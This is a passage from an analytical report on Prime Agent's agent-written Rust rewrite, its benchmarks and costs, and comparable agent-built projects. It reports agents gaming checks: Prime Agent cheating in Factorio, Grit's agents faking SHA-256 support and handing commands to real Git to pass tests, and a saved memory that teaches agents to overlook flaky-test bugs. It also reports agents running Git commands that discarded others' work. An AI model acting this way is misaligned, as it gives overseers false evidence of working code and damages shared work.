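| Harness alone, if the totals include the kernel | 1,050 MB | 157 MB | 85% |
| Whole session, if the totals leave it out | 1,210 MB | 317 MB | 74% |

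The saving is large in both cases. But a kernel can grow far beyond 80 MB, and if an agent loads a 2 GB table into Python, the harness's language has little effect on total memory use.

### How agents tuned the program

Part of the Rust version's speed comes from a separate tuning stage, which used about a sixth of the project's tokens. Thomas and colleagues describe "hillclimbing" performance with runtime benchmarks and recorded traces of real Prime Agent sessions. In hill climbing, an agent measures the program, makes a change and measures again. It keeps the change if the result improves, undoes it otherwise, and then tries another.

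The fourteenfold gain therefore combines a new language, a new structure and extensive tuning. The TypeScript version would presumably have become faster too if hundreds of agents had worked on its startup. The comparison is fair for users, who only care which version is faster, but it can't show how much of the difference came from Rust.

Woolf (2026), in *Writing Rust code that's faster than state-of-the-art libraries*, gives a more detailed account of the method. Woolf, a data scientist, had Claude Opus 4.5 write a Rust version of UMAP, an algorithm that condenses data with hundreds of columns into a few. At first Woolf told the agent to continue until the code was as fast as it could be. The agent adjusted a few settings, gained little and stopped. A more exact set of instructions worked much better:

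1. Run the benchmarks before changing anything, to establish a baseline.
2. Make every benchmark at least 1.2 times faster than that baseline.
3. Change only the library, never the benchmarks, and add no `unsafe` code.
4. Report each result against the baseline, and repeat until the ideas run out.

The agent reached the target and kept going. Woolf reports cumulative speedups of 2 to 20 times across several kinds of program and successive models. The UMAP code was in Rust from the start, so the agent found those improvements without changing languages.

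Woolf also asked for benchmarks with inputs of different sizes, up to 100,000 rows of 768 numbers, because a change that helps with a small dataset may not help with a large one. The agent measured the results with `criterion`, a Rust tool that estimates whether a difference between two runs is larger than chance would explain.

The more changes agents try, the more chance can distort the best reading. Suppose a program takes 57 ms to start on average, and individual readings typically vary by about 2 ms. If agents try 100 changes that have no effect, the best reading will be around 52 ms, and an agent that relies on it will overestimate the saving by about 5 ms. Measuring the finished program again removes this error, which would be tiny beside Prime Agent's saving of 684 ms.

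### Tuning to the test

A more serious risk is that agents improve the benchmark results without improving the program much. The company reports startup time and memory use, which are also obvious targets for tuning. If the agents tuned the program using the same tests, the reported results may be better than users would get in other situations.

An agent can improve a startup or memory result without cheating, while making something else slower. It might make the program accept keystrokes early and read the settings only when the user sends a message. Measured startup time would fall, but the first reply would come later. It might also keep only the end of a long session in memory, which would save space but make scrolling back slower. Users might like both changes, but these two benchmarks would measure only the benefit.

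Agents can also cheat outright, which Woolf thought likely enough to forbid in capital letters. Prime Agent itself ignored a similar warning in Factorio. The traces of real sessions should have helped prevent this, because nobody designed the work in them as a speed test. If a change sped up launches but slowed down everything else, the slowdown would show up when agents replayed the traces, provided that they measured the whole session.

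Outsiders could check for overtuning with two fairly easy tests that don't require a real model or much money. They could load sessions of 1, 10 and 100 MiB to see whether the memory saving holds at all three sizes. They could also time both versions from launch to the first model request, which would include any work the program had deferred.

### Is it faster than most harnesses?

The company's claim to beat "most" coding harnesses on speed and resource use is plausible, since many still run on JavaScript and "most" allows for exceptions. Noqta's *jcode* (2026) reports that the Rust harness jcode starts in 14 ms. *abstract-cli 0.1.9* reports peak memory of 4.9 MB for its own harness, also written in Rust, and 332.5 MB for Claude Code.

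These numbers aren't directly comparable. The Claude Code figure comes from a standard timing command that doesn't add up memory across a tree of processes, and the test probably involved no long session. Comparing the figures anyway would make the old Prime Agent seem to use more than three times as much memory as Claude Code, and the new one about 30 percent less. A useful ranking would need every harness to load an equally long conversation on the same machine, with the same rules for when to stop the clock and which processes to include.

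### What the faster startup is worth

Runta's *Comprehensive harness evaluation*, also called FrontierHarness Eval, indicates how long agents take to do real work. Runta, which sells an environment for running agents, tested 12 configurations of nine harnesses, each on 30 software tasks. All 360 trials used the model Kimi K3 and started from the same saved machine state.

Dai (2026), who announced the results, explains that a model provider may keep text from an earlier run in its cache for hours. If someone tries out a harness on a task on Tuesday and benchmarks it on Wednesday, the harness looks cheaper than it is, and the reason does not appear in the logs. Runta therefore ran none of the tasks before the formal test.

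OpenAI's Codex had the highest pass rate, 66.7 percent, and its median successful task took 6 minutes 43 seconds, or 403 seconds. If a harness started 0.684 seconds sooner, the saving on such a task would be

0.684 / 403 = 0.0017, or about 0.2 percent.

Prime Agent was not in the test, but the choice of harness makes little difference to this estimate. The medians ranged from 5 minutes 41 seconds to 9 minutes 38 seconds, which puts the saving between 0.1 and 0.2 percent, even over thousands of tasks.

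The length of a harness's instructions can matter much more than its startup time, because the model has to process them before it can reply. In *Nine coding harnesses vs. your laptop*, nasutton measured this delay with a model running on a MacBook Pro. The first token took 12 seconds with the shortest opening prompt, which was 1,171 tokens long, and 226 seconds with OpenCode's 18,046-token prompt.

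The laptop processed about 90 tokens a second, so cutting 62 tokens from the prompt would save as much time as the Rust version saves at startup. Even at 10,000 tokens a second, nasutton's figure for data centers, OpenCode's prompt would take 1.8 seconds and Pi's 2,008-token prompt would take 0.2. The difference is still more than twice the startup time saved by the Rust version. nasutton develops a harness designed for laptops and so has a reason to emphasize this problem, but the arithmetic is easy to check.

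People will still notice the faster startup, because 0.7 seconds is long enough to be annoying and 0.05 seconds feels immediate. It also helps when a script starts the harness separately for many very short jobs. If each job takes 5 seconds, saving 0.68 seconds cuts the total time by about 14 percent.

### What the lower memory use is worth

The memory saving is more valuable, because memory often limits how many agents a machine can run. Dividing 8,000 MB by the two totals gives

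8,000 / 1,130.0 = 7.1 and 8,000 / 237.3 = 33.7.

By this measure, a machine with 8 GB of memory could hold 7 sessions before the rewrite and 33 after it. If the operating system uses 1 GB, the numbers fall to 6 and 29, but the new version still fits nearly five times as many.

This calculation assumes that every session uses as much memory as the one in the benchmark. One daemon serves all the sessions on a machine, so each additional session should use less memory than the first. Rivet measures the memory added by each new instance with what it calls the staircase method. The tester records the memory in use, starts one more instance, waits for it to settle and records the memory again. The tester repeats this several times and averages the increases. The same method would show how many Prime Agent sessions actually fit.

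Each subagent in the Rust project probably used less memory than the benchmark session. At 1,130 MB each, the 100 or more subagents on each machine would have needed at least 113 GB, which is a lot for a rented machine with eight cores. Most of them probably had histories much smaller than 10 MiB, and subagents in the same tree could share a worker process.

Four cores may not keep up with 33 sessions, even if the sessions fit in memory. If the agents send their heavy jobs to other sandboxes, as they did in the Rust project, memory is more likely to be the limit, and the memory saving is more useful.

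Someone with a single session on a modern laptop may never notice the difference. With ten long sessions open, memory use would total about 11.3 GB and 2.4 GB, which could determine whether a 16 GB laptop has enough left for a browser and a compiler. The lower memory use could also prevent the shutdowns that *Prospero* describes as a problem.

### Testing whether it codes better

These benchmarks don't measure whether Prime Agent now writes better code or writes it more cheaply, because they used a scripted model that solves no programming problems and costs nothing to use. The port was also supposed to send real models the same requests as before, so there is no obvious reason to expect better answers.

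Tests with real models show where harnesses do differ. For imec's *Does your harness matter more than your model?*, the Belgian research center ran Claude Code, Codex and Pi on the same 64 coding tasks. These are the results with GLM-5.3 Flash:

| Harness | Tasks solved | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost of GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 33 | 192 million | 2.1 million | $22.80 |
| Claude Code | 32 | 480 million | 4.0 million | $45 |
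| Pi | 32 | 366 million | 3.8 million | $45 |

The three harnesses solved almost the same number of tasks, but Codex cost about half as much as each of the others. It used far fewer tokens and occupied the GPU chips that ran the model for about half as long. Starting each task 0.684 seconds sooner would save 44 seconds of agent time across all 64 tasks, out of 6.6 hours for Codex and more than 15 hours for each of the others.

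Small tests like these can't reliably show which of two harnesses with similar pass rates is better. Codex came first in Runta's evaluation, 10 percentage points ahead of Oh My Pi. But it came last in Composio's *8 Best AI Agent Harnesses in 2026*, which also used Kimi K3, solving 17 of 25 tasks while Oh My Pi solved 22. The tasks were different, and chance has a large effect with so few attempts. For Codex's 20 successes in 30 attempts in Runta's test, the usual 95 percent margin of error is about 17 points either way.

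A proper test would run the last TypeScript version and the Rust version on the same tasks with the same model and settings. It would record the pass rate, along with the tokens and cost of every attempt, including the failures. DeepSWE, a set of long programming tasks, would be a reasonable choice. Epoch AI describes it as 113 original tasks from 91 open-source projects, with each configuration attempting every task four times. The graders check what the finished program does and don't require a particular solution.

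Elapsed time would be the least reliable result. The release note *DeepSWE v1.1* explains that the benchmark no longer reports it because it depends heavily on the machine and on how busy the model provider is. Alternating runs of the two versions would help, since both would run under similar conditions.

Four attempts at each of the 113 tasks would give 452 attempts per version. If about half succeeded, the margin of error for the difference in pass rates would be at most about 6.5 percentage points. This would be precise enough to detect a serious fault, but confirming a 2-point difference would take about 4,800 attempts per version.

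If the port is faithful, the two versions should solve about as many tasks and use about as many tokens. A clear difference in either would suggest that the parity checks missed something. The test should also include runs that go badly wrong. In imec's trials with Pi, one or two agents kept getting stuck and produced repetitive nonsense until they hit a four-hour limit, which is as much time as the Rust version saves in 21,000 cold starts. The imec figures for Pi exclude those runs.

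## How the project compares with other programs written by agents

Several other teams used agents to write or port large programs in 2026, and some published their costs and mistakes, which Prime Intellect did not do in its announcement. Most of these accounts also come from companies that sell AI models or coding tools, but a few describe the teams' failures in useful detail.

### Bun

The closest comparison is the port of Bun from Zig to Rust. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, and Claude Code, Anthropic's harness, runs on it. In May 2026 Bun's creator, Jarred, used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to complete the port in 11 days. The original had 535,496 lines of Zig, excluding comments, and the port added just over a million lines to the project.

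Before any agent wrote Rust, Jarred spent about three hours with Claude deciding how to translate common patterns in the Zig code into Rust. Agents then examined every field of every data structure to work out how long its contents had to stay in memory, because Rust requires this information. After a trial on three files, the agents translated all 1,448 at up to 1,300 lines a minute, but none of the code worked yet.

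Next, 64 agents divided up about 16,000 compiler errors by crate and worked on fixing them. The agents then worked through Bun's test suite, which could test the Rust version without changes because it is written in TypeScript. On one Linux system, the suite runs more than 60,000 tests, which make 1.39 million checks. Two days after the first full run, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. On 14 May every test passed on all six platforms, and Jarred merged the port. Jarred reports that nobody skipped or deleted a test.

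One agent wrote each change, two looked for faults and a fourth applied the corrections. The reviewers saw only the changed code, not the writer's reasoning. Prime Intellect's process was similar but used one reviewer and a separate verifier.

Jarred's agents had to share copies of the repository, which made his set-up weaker than Prime Intellect's in one respect. Bun's repository is so large that 64 separate copies would not have fitted on the disk. Within about two minutes, one agent ran a Git command that set aside every agent's unfinished work, and another ran one that discarded uncommitted changes. Jarred banned such commands and divided the agents among four worktrees, 16 to each. Later, Bun's stress tests filled the disk and crashed the machine several times. Prime Intellect's separate worktrees and sandboxes should have prevented both problems.

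The port introduced 19 known regressions, meaning things that used to work and no longer did. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. Here is one of them in simplified form:

```
assert(addFile());          // Zig
debug_assert!(add_file());  // Rust
```

The Zig line always adds the file and then checks the result. Rust removes the whole `debug_assert!` line from release builds, so the version that users get never added the file, though debug builds still worked. Jarred's team has fixed all 19 regressions, and by Jarred's count the new version also fixes 128 bugs in the last Zig version.

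Claude Code has used the Rust version of Bun since a release on 17 June. Willison checked this by searching the Claude Code program file, where he found the names of 563 Rust source files. Claude Code's median startup time on Linux fell from 517 to 464 milliseconds, and Jarred writes that otherwise "barely anyone noticed." Bun 1.4.0, the first version in Rust, was still only a test release in mid-July, so Claude Code's users had the Rust version before most Bun users did.

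### Ports that replaced one piece at a time

Jarred ported everything at once because a gradual port needs temporary code to connect the old and new parts. Toub and a team of agents instead ported GitHub's harness, the Copilot runtime, gradually. According to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026), the port took 128 pull requests, with automated tests and human review, while GitHub kept releasing new versions. The remaining TypeScript called the new Rust code through an interface called N-API.

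*GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026) reports that the port took about 14.5 weeks and cost roughly $120,000 in tokens. In GitHub's benchmarks, the new runtime was 3 to 6 times faster when it ran as a separate process and 6 to 21 times faster when an application loaded it into its own process. Loading it this way is still optional.

GitHub advertised the port as the work of "just one engineer and a team of agents". Jovanović calls this true in a narrow sense, because Toub's teammates reviewed the work and built the parts that connect the runtime to other programming languages. *Making the migration affordable* (Downie, 2026) quotes Toub as saying that the project was completed "primarily by a single developer" in a few months. Toub estimates that a whole team would have needed a year or two without agents.

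A gradual port is slower, but users try each piece before the next one arrives, so a new fault is easier to trace. *Lessons from building Copilot Cowork* (Jaloza, 2026) reports that Microsoft also moved Copilot Cowork's runtime from Python to Rust while customers were using the product. On a much smaller scale, Danjou, who can't write Rust, had agents port a Python command-line tool one command at a time, over more than forty pull requests. Prime Agent's users received the whole Rust version in a single release, so Prime Intellect's staff had to find most of the faults beforehand.

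Pi, the program Prime Agent grew out of, also has an independent Rust port called pi_agent_rust. Its Docs.rs page, *pi_agent_rust 0.3.0*, says existing tools are slow to start, use too many resources and are unreliable. Prime Intellect made much the same case months later. Ecosyste.ms, which collects data on open-source projects, recorded 767 stars (users' bookmarks) and 91 copies by other developers in April 2026. These figures show some interest in the port but not how many people use it.

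Docs.rs, which automatically builds documentation for Rust packages, failed to build version 0.3.0 and lists 0.1.23 as the last version it built successfully. The documentation service's set-up can cause such a failure, so it doesn't mean the program is broken. The cost of this port and the share of it that agents wrote are unclear. Prime Intellect probably couldn't have saved much work by starting from the port, because Prime Agent had changed a lot since it split from Pi.

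### Programs written from scratch

Agents that write a new program have no old version to translate, but they may still have something to check their work against. In Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler in Rust over two weeks, without internet access. The work took nearly 2,000 sessions and cost just under $20,000. The compiler has 100,000 lines of code and can build the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, for three kinds of processor.

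No agent was in charge. Each one chose a task, claimed it by writing a small text file, did the work and merged it. When a session ended, a loop started a new one. Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, worked mostly on tests and on making their output easy for agents to use. Claude would spend hours running tests, so Carlini added an option that ran a sample of 1 or 10 percent of them.

The compiler passed 99 percent of most test suites, but Carlini does not consider it a replacement for a real compiler. Its assembler and linker, which handle the last steps of building a program, were unfinished. Even with every optimization on, it produced slower code than the standard compiler GCC does with every optimization off. It also relied on GCC for one stage of starting Linux on PCs because its own output was too large. Toward the end of its development, new features often broke old ones.

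**FastRender**, Cursor's browser project, used far more agents than Carlini's 16. In *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026), the engineer behind the project explains that nobody could steer a run after it started, only stop it. The longest run lasted about a week. The agents had copies of the official web standards, compared screenshots of their pages with reference images, and received error messages from the Rust compiler.

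Lin also let agents merge code with small errors, since waiting for every commit to compile would have held up the work. Other agents usually fixed the errors a few commits later, and the error rate stayed stable. Prime Intellect had far fewer changes to merge, so it could require each one to pass its checks before merging.

The agents wrote well over a million lines of Rust. FastRender could display Wikipedia and CNN, a little slowly, but an agent had switched off JavaScript because the JavaScript engine was unfinished. Lin intended the browser as a hard problem that Cursor could use to study how large groups of agents behave, not as a browser for real use.

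Grit is a version of Git that Scott Chacon, a co-founder of GitHub and of the software company GitButler, had AI agents write in Rust. Git began as a collection of separate commands, which makes it awkward to build into other programs, and Chacon wanted a version that works as a library. The agents had an unusually detailed target because Git has about 42,000 tests of how it should behave. Chacon reports in *Grit* that the new version passes 41,715 of 42,001 tests, or 99.3 percent, and that the work used about 45 billion tokens and cost between $10,000 and $15,000.

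The work took about a week in April and another in June. Chacon spent a few hours a day on it, mostly steering agents, merging their changes and finding out what had gone wrong. In April one agent broke the testing program, and the share of passing tests appeared to collapse. Chacon concluded that running so many agents in parallel was doing more harm than good and nearly gave up. In June another agent found the mistake, and the pass rate returned to around 80 percent.

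The table puts the main projects side by side. The agent numbers are the approximate peak at any one time.

| Project | Main checks | Agents at once | What people did | Token cost | In real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime Agent | The TypeScript version | 200 | Built the checks, discussed priorities | Not published | Yes |
| Bun | Its existing test suite | 64 | Planned the port, watched the agents, corrected their instructions | $165,000 | Yes |
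| Copilot runtime | Automated tests, regular releases | Not published | Led the port, reviewed code | $120,000 | Yes |
| C compiler | Test suites, GCC | 16 | Wrote tests and a simple harness | $20,000 | No |
| FastRender | Web standards, screenshots | 2,000 | Set the goals | Not published | No |
| Grit | Git's test suite | Dozens | Steered agents, merged changes | $10,000–15,000 | No |
| One-agent browser | Probably the developer's own judgment | 1 | Directed the agent throughout | Not published | No |

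### More agents or better checks?

The last project in the table is a browser. A programmer known as embedding-shapes, infuriated by the hype around FastRender, built it with a single agent, OpenAI's Codex. Willison (2026) reports in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* that it took three days and 20,000 lines of Rust. The browser uses no outside Rust libraries, but it relies on the operating system to draw images and text.

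FastRender had around 80 times as much code as the one-agent browser. Willison opened the same personal website in both. The one-agent browser put everything in the right place but left out an image. FastRender got most of the page right but repeated a closing quotation mark several times, as he describes in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*.

The comparison was unfair, because FastRender's agents were trying to cover much more of the web's standards, including JavaScript, and one website is a tiny test. Still, a basic browser clearly didn't require the sophisticated system of many agents and the millions of lines of code that Willison had expected.

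A small port by Ladybird, an independent browser project, provides similar evidence. The project used Claude Code and Codex to translate part of its JavaScript engine into Rust. Its developer, whom Willison (2026) quotes, gave the agents hundreds of small prompts and decided what to port and in what order. Both versions had to produce byte-for-byte identical output. The port took two weeks and came to about 25,000 lines.

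That is about 1,800 lines a day, while the Bun port added about 92,000. More agents let a team finish much more code in the same time, but they don't explain why the code works, since Ladybird's developer got identical output with hardly any parallel work.

The quality of the checks explains more. Prime Agent, Bun and the Copilot runtime replaced working programs, so their developers could compare old and new behavior in detail. These three are also the only programs in the table that people use. FastRender had plenty of agents, but they could check its pages only against written standards and some reference images.

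Checks also determine how many agents can be useful. Carlini's 16 agents worked well while hundreds of tests were failing, because each could take a different one. But compiling the Linux kernel was a single test. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so 16 agents achieved little more than one would have.

Carlini solved this by using GCC as a known-good compiler. Suppose the kernel had 1,000 files. The test would compile 900 of them with GCC and 100 with the new compiler. If the kernel worked, those 100 files were fine. If it failed, the agent would switch half of the 100 back to GCC and try again, until only a few files could be causing the failure. Each agent got a different random selection of files and so tended to find different bugs, which split one large task into many small ones. Some faults appeared only when two particular files were compiled together,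 and the agents needed a further search to find them.

Grit shows that a large test suite is not enough to ensure that a rewrite works. Git can identify stored files with either of two mathematical functions, the older SHA-1 or the newer SHA-256. A few tests create a SHA-256 repository, but they only check that Git reports the right setting and never save anything in the repository. The agents made Grit report SHA-256 while it kept using SHA-1, so it passed those tests but did not work at all in a real SHA-256 repository. In other cases, agents had Grit pass commands to the original Git instead of carrying them out itself. Chacon noticed this because too many tests were passing too quickly.

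There are other explanations for the pattern. A port is easier than a new program, regardless of the tests. FastRender and the C compiler date from the first months of 2026, and Bun used a stronger model than either. The teams' goals also differed, since Carlini and Lin were running experiments, while Bun's team had users to keep and later completed 11 rounds of security review. There are too few projects to separate these causes.

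Chacon's experience also suggests that planning matters. Chacon made the most progress by telling agents to start with Git's most basic commands and then build the commands that depend on them, as an experienced programmer would. Progress slowed whenever Chacon tried running more agents instead of thinking the work through. Prime Intellect's root agent also sorted tasks by their dependencies.

### What the rewrite would have cost

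Thomas and colleagues give a token total but no cost. Fresh input, cached input and output each have their own price, so the bill is

cost = *F* × *f* + *C* × *c* + *O* × *o*,

where *F*, *C* and *O* are the numbers of fresh, cached and output tokens in millions, and *f*, *c* and *o* are the prices per million.

Bun's figures show how this works. Prices of $10, $1 and $50 are a guess, but they come very close to Jarred's estimate of $165,000:

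5,900 × $10 + 72,000 × $1 + 690 × $50 = $165,500.

Output accounted for about a fifth of that cost and cached input for 44 percent.

Prime Intellect has not published how its 228.7 billion tokens divide into fresh input, cached input and output. This estimate assumes the same mix as Bun's, which was 7.5 percent fresh input, 91.6 percent cached input and 0.9 percent output. At Bun's average price of $2.10 per million tokens, the project would have cost about $480,000.

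Open models are usually much cheaper. Round prices of $1 for fresh input, $0.20 for cached input and $3 for output, which are an illustration and not GLM-5.3's list prices, would give

17,200 × $1 + 209,500 × $0.20 + 2,000 × $3 = $65,100.

Two other projects provide a rough check. Chacon spent an average of 22 to 33 cents per million tokens on Grit, which used 45 billion tokens. That spending included subscriptions and some cheap models. In imec's tests of three harnesses, the GPUs that ran GLM-5.3 Flash cost 9 to 12 cents per million tokens, excluding any profit for a provider.

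| Basis for the price | Per million tokens | Whole project |
|---|---|---|
| Bun's average | $2.10 | $480,000 |
| Grit's average | $0.22–0.33 | $51,000–76,000 |
| Illustrative open-model prices | $0.28 | $65,000 |
| GPUs for GLM-5.3 Flash | $0.09–0.12 | $21,000–28,000 |

A customer would probably have paid tens of thousands of dollars, or somewhat over $100,000 if GLM-5.3's prices are twice those in the illustration. Prime Intellect ran the model on its own service, so its expense was the hardware and any business it turned away. These figures exclude sandboxes, the two rented machines and staff time.

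The borrowed token mix adds less uncertainty to the $65,000 estimate than the price does. *Fable 5 wrote a Windows kernel in 38 minutes* describes a much smaller project, and its token figures work out to 98.5 percent cached input and 1.5 percent output, with almost no fresh input. That mix would lower the estimate to about $55,000. A screen in Willison's interview with Lin apparently shows one group of FastRender agents sending the model 12.9 billion tokens and receiving 514 million, an output share of 3.8 percent. With that share and Bun's balance of fresh and cached input, the estimate would rise to about $84,000. Without any caching, the cost would have been about $233,000.

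Three of the projects cost similar amounts per line of code: about 15 cents for the Copilot runtime, 16 cents for Bun and 20 cents for the C compiler. Grit cost 3 or 4 cents per line. The number of lines is a poor measure of a program's value, and agents can write far more lines than a program needs, as happened with the two browsers.

Comparisons with human labor are even less certain. Jarred thinks that three engineers who knew Bun well would have needed about a year, during which they could not have improved anything else. But he also writes that Bun would never have done this. The realistic alternative was to keep the Zig version and continue fixing its memory bugs one at a time. For such projects, agents mainly make it affordable to do work that nobody would have paid programmers to do.

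### Results that fall short of the announcement

Cursor's announcement of FastRender met with skepticism, especially after readers noticed that the project was failing its own automatic tests and had no instructions for building it. Cursor soon added instructions, which Willison followed to build a working browser. The faults in how it displayed pages persuaded him that the agents had written their own display code instead of wrapping an existing browser.

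Even so, the claim "from scratch" was partly wrong. The agents had brought in and modified an existing layout library, which arranges items on a page, and one had added an existing JavaScript engine because the project's own was not ready. Lin replied that the instructions never specified which parts the agents had to write themselves, and that a new experiment was removing the layout library completely.

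The headline on Chacon's post describes Grit as passing "the entire C Git test suite", although 286 tests were not passing and Chacon had deliberately skipped some areas, such as email. In the post itself, however, Chacon warns that "nobody has used this for anything real yet", that Grit can be extremely slow, and that it may damage users' data. GitButler's *Grit*, the project's page, states that agents wrote nearly all of the code to pass those tests.

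Grit also raised a legal question, because Git's license, the GPL, requires anyone who distributes a modified version to keep the same license. Chacon decided that Grit is different enough not to count as a modified version and released it under the permissive MIT license. Readers objected in cbrewster's *Grit* thread on the forum Hacker News, and Chacon replied that Grit does not copy protected expression. Prime Agent avoids this problem because both it and Pi already used the MIT license.

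### Code that nobody has read

Jovanović writes that no human read all 800,000 lines of Rust in the Copilot runtime. At 500 lines an hour, which is fast for careful review, one person would need 1,600 hours, or 40 working weeks, to read them. That is nearly three times as long as the port took. A team that read every line would lose most of the time that agents save.

For Bun, Jarred checked the process that produced the code. Jarred read much of the Rust beside the original Zig and made sure the reviewing agents were catching real differences. When agents kept making the same mistake, Jarred changed their instructions and had them redo the work instead of correcting the code by hand. Jarred also argues that the team can maintain the new code because it follows the old code so closely that anyone who understands one understands the other.

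This worked well but not perfectly. Bun keeps a list of long file names in blocks of memory. Each block had room for 2,048 names in the Zig version, but an agent wrote 64 in the Rust version and added a comment saying that this was a stand-in until a later phase. Nobody replaced the number, and the tests passed anyway. The limit on names fell from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects reached it and crashed.

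The day after the merge, a user reported that the code failed basic checks by Miri, a tool that finds memory errors the Rust compiler can't detect. Bun now runs Miri on a growing part of its code. About 4 percent of the Rust lines are in `unsafe` blocks, mostly because Bun depends on large libraries in C and C++. Jarred expects that share to fall.

Some readers also disliked how the decision came about. In legerdemain's Hacker News thread, they recalled an early comment that there was "a very high chance all this code gets thrown out completely". One thought Jarred should have been open about the plan from the start, and another replied that he could not have known whether the port would work. Jarred's later account of a week-long trial that went better than expected supports the second view.

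Carlini's own project depended on agents working without supervision, but Carlini, who used to look for security holes in companies' products, worries about programmers releasing software that they have "never personally verified." Carlini writes that a program is rarely finished just because its tests pass, though it is easy to assume so.

Only part of Jarred's defense applies to Prime Intellect. Its checks against the original were strong, but its agents reorganized the code while translating it, so knowing the TypeScript version helps less in finding a fault in the Rust one. The smaller files and one-way dependencies should make up for some of this. Agents will probably do much of the maintenance too, and they have to read unfamiliar code at the start of every session anyway. Carlini's compiler shows the danger of relying on agents completely. By the end of that project, they could hardly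 add a feature without breaking another, though newer models may do better.

Some companies also want to replace much older software this way. A Microsoft job advertisement set a target of "1 engineer, 1 month, 1 million lines of code" for replacing the company's C and C++ by 2030. *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer* calls it dangerously naive to suggest that a few engineers with AI can modernize millions of lines in months, and warns that company boards will be eager to believe it. Measured in lines alone, the Bun port beat Microsoft's target. But Bun had tests that made more than a million checks, and its original designer was watching the agents. Many old systems in banks and governments have no such tests, and their designers are not there to check the work.

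## Whether an agent rewriting its own code counts as self-improvement

Prime Intellect calls Prime Agent "self-improving" and says that it rewrote itself. People use such phrases for at least three different things:

- An agent rewrites its harness so that the program runs faster or is easier to maintain, but behaves as before.
- An agent changes its own instructions, skills and notes so that it does later tasks better.
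- AI systems develop a more capable AI model.

The Rust rewrite is an example of the first, because GLM-5.3's weights did not change during the project and the parity checks were meant to keep Prime Agent's behavior the same.

The Rust port doesn't count as self-improvement under Prime Intellect's own definition, because it aimed to keep the agent's behavior the same. In its technical report, the company defines self-improvement as turning evidence from past work into saved harness state that changes later behavior, while the model's weights stay fixed.

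Improvement can build on itself only if each round makes the next one bigger or easier. The savings from the Rust rewrite are useful, but a team can make them only once. The rewrite cut the cold start by 684 milliseconds, to 52, so a second rewrite could save less than a tenth as much. It also cut memory use in the benchmark by 893 MB, to 237 MB, which is the most a second rewrite could save.

### How Prime Agent revises its own notes

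The company's definition fits a different feature, the `/refine` command. It comes from Continual Harness, an earlier design by Seth Karten and others, which treats the changeable part of a harness as four components:

*H* = (*ρ*, *G*, *K*, *M*)

Here *ρ* stands for instructions, *G* for descriptions of reusable subagents, *K* for skills and *M* for memory. A memory is a fact, while a skill is a procedure that can include working code. The agent can add, read, change or delete entries of each kind.

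When someone runs `/refine`, a separate model call reads the record of what the agent tried and what happened, then proposes the smallest edit that should help. The harness applies the edit between turns and logs what prompted it. According to Prime Intellect's launch post, the command can't change the basic system prompt, and users can undo a bad edit by its ID. The agent can also start a refinement itself when it notices a repeated failure or a useful trick.

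The launch post gives this example of a saved memory:

```
rlm.harness.create_memory("flaky test pattern", "retry three times before failing")
```

A flaky test sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code. If the cause is a slow network, remembering to retry the test saves time. But if a real bug makes the test fail one time in ten, an agent that retries three times will report a failure only when all four attempts fail, or once in 10,000 runs. The agent has learned to overlook the bug, and if it saved that memory for all sessions, later agents will overlook it too. Prime Agent's cheating in Factorio was a worse case of the same problem, because `/refine` preserved whatever raised the score.

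Agents seem to use the skills they save. In *Continual Harness*, Karten reports results from 25 games in ARC-AGI-3, a test where an agent has to work out the rules of unfamiliar games. Saved skills supplied 62 percent of the agent's actions, which spared it from exploring the same things again. That figure measures how often the agent reused its skills, not how good they were. Karten names stricter auditing of the evidence behind each refinement as the next step.

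In its technical report, Prime Intellect credits Prime Agent with raising the score on this test from 30 to 95.5 percent. But the comparison relies on official results, because the company's own runs of the rival harnesses scored below the published figures. Prime Intellect acknowledges that the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the harness, let alone that of `/refine`.

Some researchers let agents change more of the harness than Prime Agent does. In *Self-Harness* (2026), an agent looks for patterns in its own failures and proposes small changes to its harness, each aimed at one cause. This adapts the harness to a particular model, which can be a drawback when the model changes. *Self-Improvement Memory Enables Continual Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that a harness evolved with Claude Opus scored 68.41 with Google's Gemini, while the original harness scored 73.89. A port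 that keeps behavior the same avoids this problem, which matters for Prime Agent because it works with more than 20 model providers.

### An outside test of the notes

*Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) tested whether Prime Agent's saved notes help when similar work comes back. In each puzzle, the agent had to infer from examples the rule that turns one colored grid into another. It met 25 rules eight times each, always with a new grid and in a new conversation, so only its notes could carry over. The agent lost one point for each wrong answer or request for another example, and 16 points for failing a puzzle.

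After these 200 puzzles, Lenton and colleagues froze the notes and gave the agent 100 new puzzles that used the same rules. They compared its spending with that of an identical agent whose notes they had wiped before every puzzle:

*S* = (*U*₀ − *U*) / *U*₀

*U*₀ is the average spending without notes and *U* is the average with them. If the notes cut the average from 8 points to 6, *S* is 0.25. These are the savings with two models:

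| Set-up | GLM-5.3 Flash | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prime Agent as shipped | 0.25 | −0.01 |
| Prime Agent with expert guidance | 0.74 | 0.03 |
| No harness, earlier examples shown again | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| No harness, one saved program per rule | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Prime Agent with a retrained model | Not tested | 0.57 |

As shipped, Prime Agent did worse than a simple program that stored the examples the model had already paid for and showed them again. GLM-5.3 Flash had written down a rule for every type of puzzle, but the harness showed it only six notes per puzzle and selected them without information about the next puzzle. As a result, the model saw the right rule on only 40 of 154 occasions. The expert guidance was to write a program for each rule, test it on the examples, save it and reuse it. This guidance nearly tripled the saving for GLM-5.3 Flash but had no measurable effect for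 the smaller Qwen model.

In this test, notes helped the agent repeat familiar work, but no kind of note measurably helped with 100 further puzzles whose rules it had never seen. Training Qwen to imitate GLM-5.3 Flash, which changed its weights, cut the cost of those puzzles by 29 percent.

The test may have understated Prime Agent's abilities. Its Python skills, including `refine`, failed to load, so the agents probably couldn't start a refinement themselves, although automatic refinement was switched on. Most of the runs used fairly small models, and Lenton's employer also builds agent systems. Still, the fault with the six notes is specific enough for Prime Intellect to check, and a faithful port would carry it over into Rust.

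### Can agents develop better models?

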